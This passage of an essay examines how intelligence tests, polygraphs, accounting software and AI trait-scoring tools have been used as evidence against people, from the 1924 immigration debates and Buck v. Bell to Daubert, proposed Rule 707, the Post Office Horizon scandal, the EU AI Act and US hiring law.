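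In Brigham's data, immigrants who had lived in America for five years or less had an average mental age of about 11.3, and the average rose steadily with time in the country, to about 13.7 for those who had been there for more than 20 years. The obvious explanation is that people do better on an American test once they have learned English and become familiar with American products such as Crisco. Brigham instead concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before. Both explanations fit the averages. Testing the same men again some years later could have distinguished between them, but he had no such data.

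In 1930 Brigham withdrew his conclusions. He had decided that the parts of the Army tests measured different things, so adding their scores together made no sense, and that psychologists could not use existing tests to compare national or racial groups. He wrote that his study was "without foundation". His retraction came six years after Congress had passed a new immigration law.

### Did the tests shape the Immigration Act of 1924?

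The 1924 Act set each country's yearly quota at 2% of the people born there who were living in America at the 1890 census. A 1921 law had used 3% and the 1910 census. Most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived after 1890, so using the 1890 census cut their numbers sharply. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000.

Gould thought the Army tests mattered a great deal. He wrote that members of Congress continually invoked the Army data in their debates, and that they chose the 1890 census to keep out the peoples whom Brigham had ranked lowest.

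Two Harvard psychologists, Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein, checked the record in a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*. Intelligence testing came up once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, and the speaker criticised it. The leading testers did not testify. Snyderman and Herrnstein also reported that most testers had not seen their results as an argument for restriction.

Snyderman and Herrnstein have the better evidence on direct influence, because they counted the references to the tests. The dates also support them, since Congress had adopted quotas two years before Brigham's book appeared and had been trying to restrict immigration for decades. But a count of references would miss members who had absorbed the idea from newspapers or popular books. The House immigration committee also had its own "expert eugenics agent", Harry Laughlin, who presented figures on how many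 foreign-born people were in prisons and asylums. He brought eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children, into the hearings, although the testers themselves did not testify. Congress would probably have passed much the same law without the Army tests, which gave respectable support to people who had already decided.

### Sterilisation laws

Scores had a more direct effect on sterilisation. Laughlin drafted a model law for the compulsory sterilisation of people he considered unfit, and Virginia passed one based on it in 1924. The state's test case was Carrie Buck, a young woman in an institution. An intelligence test gave her a mental age of nine, and her mother had scored just under eight. To show that the defect was hereditary, the state also needed evidence about Buck's baby, who was about seven months old, and a social worker testified that there was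 a look about the child that was "not quite normal".

The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and doctors sterilised Carrie Buck. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under similar laws. The Nazi government followed the American precedent, as Andrews and colleagues describe, and sterilised over 400,000 people against their will.

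### From *Frye* to *Daubert*

While officials were acting on test scores, courts began to restrict one type of machine finding. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted the jury to hear that he had passed Marston's blood-pressure test for deception. The appeal court in Washington upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow this. It held that an expert could rely on a scientific method only if the method had gained "general acceptance" in its field.

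The *Frye* test protects juries from novel methods without requiring judges to understand the science. Its weakness is that the result depends on which field the court consults. Polygraph examiners generally accept the polygraph, and a court in 1850 that consulted only phrenologists would have had to admit phrenology under this test.

The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Judges now have to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. The court suggested asking whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Some states still use *Frye*.

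Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements in general form. The side that offers an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rulemakers added this standard of proof in 2023 because many courts had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury.

Under *Daubert*, a judge considers a method's error rate, but also has to know which error rate matters. A polygraph that does well above chance on robbery suspects could pass a lenient reading of *Daubert* and still mislead a jury about a particular defendant. American military courts avoided the problem by banning polygraph evidence outright, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1998.

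### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. If a police officer runs a photograph through a face-recognition program without knowing how it works and tells the jury the result, he is not testifying as an expert. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has to show that the program is reliable.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

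The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The Justice Department replied that existing rules already covered AI evidence and that the new one "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Litigators told the committee that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

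The Washington Legal Foundation shared the committee's aims but raised a different objection. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the proposed rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for using AI output without an expert can look like encouragement to go without one.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), set out a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators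 have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it. The note also suggests telling jurors that evidence should not be "assumed to be reliable simply because it was produced by a machine".

A face-scoring program would have great difficulty meeting this draft, while the Swedish screening software might meet it when used on patients like those in its trial. But as of December 2026, courts cannot yet apply the draft. The committee decided in May to seek more expert advice before publishing the revision, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees it, sent the rule back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By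 early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed another way to close this gap, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The rule against hearsay would usually exclude the testimony if the officer were repeating another person's statement. Bellin would extend that rule to statements by AI and use its exceptions to admit the reliable ones.

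Furman's committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit for AI evidence, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. This is a good reason to doubt that hearsay law can fix the problems with AI evidence, but a weaker argument against using it to keep such evidence out. Excluding AI evidence by default would at least require the side that wants to use it to show that an exception applies.

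### The Post Office's computer

Until 2000, prosecutors who used computer records in English criminal courts had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then went back to an old presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence that it was not.

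At about the same time, the Post Office was installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The company that built it later became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Sub-postmasters' contracts made them responsible for losses, and many borrowed money to cover shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence.

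The presumption can mislead even when a system is nearly always right, because the base rate matters here too. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, that 20 sub-postmasters steal money in a year, and that software errors produce a false shortfall in 100 other branches. The software has made no such error in about 99% of branches, yet five out of six of the shortfalls it reports are false. A jury told only that the system is generally dependable would overestimate the chance that the defendant stole the money.

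A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had reported such problems. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

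Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and someone could have checked whether money was actually missing. A finding about a person's honesty would be harder to rebut.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. Article 5 bans some uses, and those bans have applied since February 2025. Other uses are "high-risk", and suppliers and users must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

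The three bans that matter most for traits all have exceptions, and none was in the European Commission's first proposal. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits campaigning groups with an important part in protecting fundamental rights as the law developed.

| Practice | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
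| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and most other settings |
| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, and categorisation in law enforcement |

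*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes among its examples of what the first ban covers police who use AI to predict riots or terrorism solely from characteristics such as facial features. The ban would therefore cover police who used a program like Wu and Zhang's to pick out future offenders. A company that used software to infer its customers' sexual orientation from photographs would break the third ban, however accurate the software was.

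Software that scores applicants for conscientiousness is a harder case. Conscientiousness is not on the list for biometric categorisation. The civil society group AlgorithmWatch says the ban on emotion recognition also covers characteristic traits, but the Act defines emotion recognition by emotions and intentions. The Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment, so a program that scored applicants for enthusiasm would probably be illegal. The law firm Freshfields (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. A seller could therefore argue that its product measures a lasting trait rather than a passing emotion, which is a much stronger claim and should need more evidence.

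The conscientiousness program would still count as high-risk, since the Act puts recruitment in that category. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The postponement also covers AI lie detectors for police and border officials, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not ban. Until December 2027, European employers can use a trait-scoring program without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Act's existing bans, data protection law and discrimination law still apply.

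### American rules on hiring

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI in hiring, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employment tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma or a pass on two general ability tests, one of them a short intelligence test. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The court held that this violated the Act even if the company had not intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

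Under this law, an employer has to prove that a test is related to the job only after someone shows that it disproportionately excludes a protected group, such as women or Black applicants. A useless test that rejects all groups at the same rate is usually legal.

Congress went further with lie detectors. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from using them on job applicants, with exceptions such as security firms, and does not apply to government agencies. Its definition of a lie detector includes similar devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. The Act might therefore cover a program that scores honesty from a face, but it probably does not cover one that scores conscientiousness.

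States and cities have added their own rules. Since 2020 Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. Since January 2026 the state has also banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. California confirmed in 2025 that its discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and employers must keep related records for four years.

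Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each sex and racial group by the rate for the most-selected group, and the employer publishes the results. The audit can reveal unequal treatment, but it does not test whether the tool measures anything. For example, a program that selected applicants by coin toss would get ratios close to 1, the best possible score.

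### Bans, proof and liability

The case for a ban is strongest for findings that become more harmful as they become more accurate. A reliable detector of sexual orientation would be more dangerous to gay people in a hostile country than an unreliable one, so proof that it worked would be no reason to allow it. A ban also spares the people it protects from having to hire a statistician. But legislators have to name the practice in advance, and a seller can avoid the ban by renaming the trait. The EU also makes exceptions for law enforcement, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom.

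Requiring proof of reliability adapts better. It can admit screening software and exclude a polygraph without a separate law for each, and it can admit a machine later if the machine improves. But proof is expensive, and judges or regulators have to understand it. The requirement also protects people only where somebody asks for proof. A court may examine a program that helped convict a defendant, but most rejected applicants never go to court.

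The case for leaving the matter to contracts and liability is that employers have a reason to avoid useless software, since they pay for it and for bad hires. HireVue, a video-interview company that Andrews and colleagues list among the sellers of trait-reading technology, stopped analysing applicants' faces and said the visual analysis had added little. It did so after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, so market pressure was not the only influence. A federal judge in California has also allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which supplies screening software to employers, so liability can reach the maker as well as the user.

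The applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the seller. The sub-postmasters did have a contract, and it made them pay for the computer's mistakes. They exposed Horizon through a civil claim by 555 people, which is good evidence that liability can work. But this took about 20 years, and legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement.

If a finding could lead to someone losing their job or liberty, requiring proof before the finding is used seems better than leaving the injured person to sue afterwards. Bans are justified for the few uses that would be wrong even if the machine were right. They may also be justified where years of testing have failed to produce adequate proof, as with polygraph screening of job applicants.

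Under any of these approaches, the person being judged may have no chance to object. Da Hora makes this complaint about face recognition in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026). A typical system reduces an aligned face of 12,544 pixels to 512 numbers, compares them with another set and reports a match if the two are close enough. An institution then treats those numbers as the person's identity, and the person has no way to contest the conversion. Da Hora thinks better accuracy cannot fix this and argues for abolishing the technology.

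The complaint accurately describes what happened to the sub-postmasters, but it does not by itself justify abolition, because some of the missing channels could be built. European data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result when certain important decisions are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer who always followed the software's score might be in the same position.

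A right to contest is more useful for some findings than for others. A man wrongly matched by face recognition may be able to prove that he was in another city. An applicant whom a program rates as unconscientious from a video has no such fact to point to, and a second video might get the same wrong score. The applicant would have to challenge the method itself, which requires data that only the seller has.
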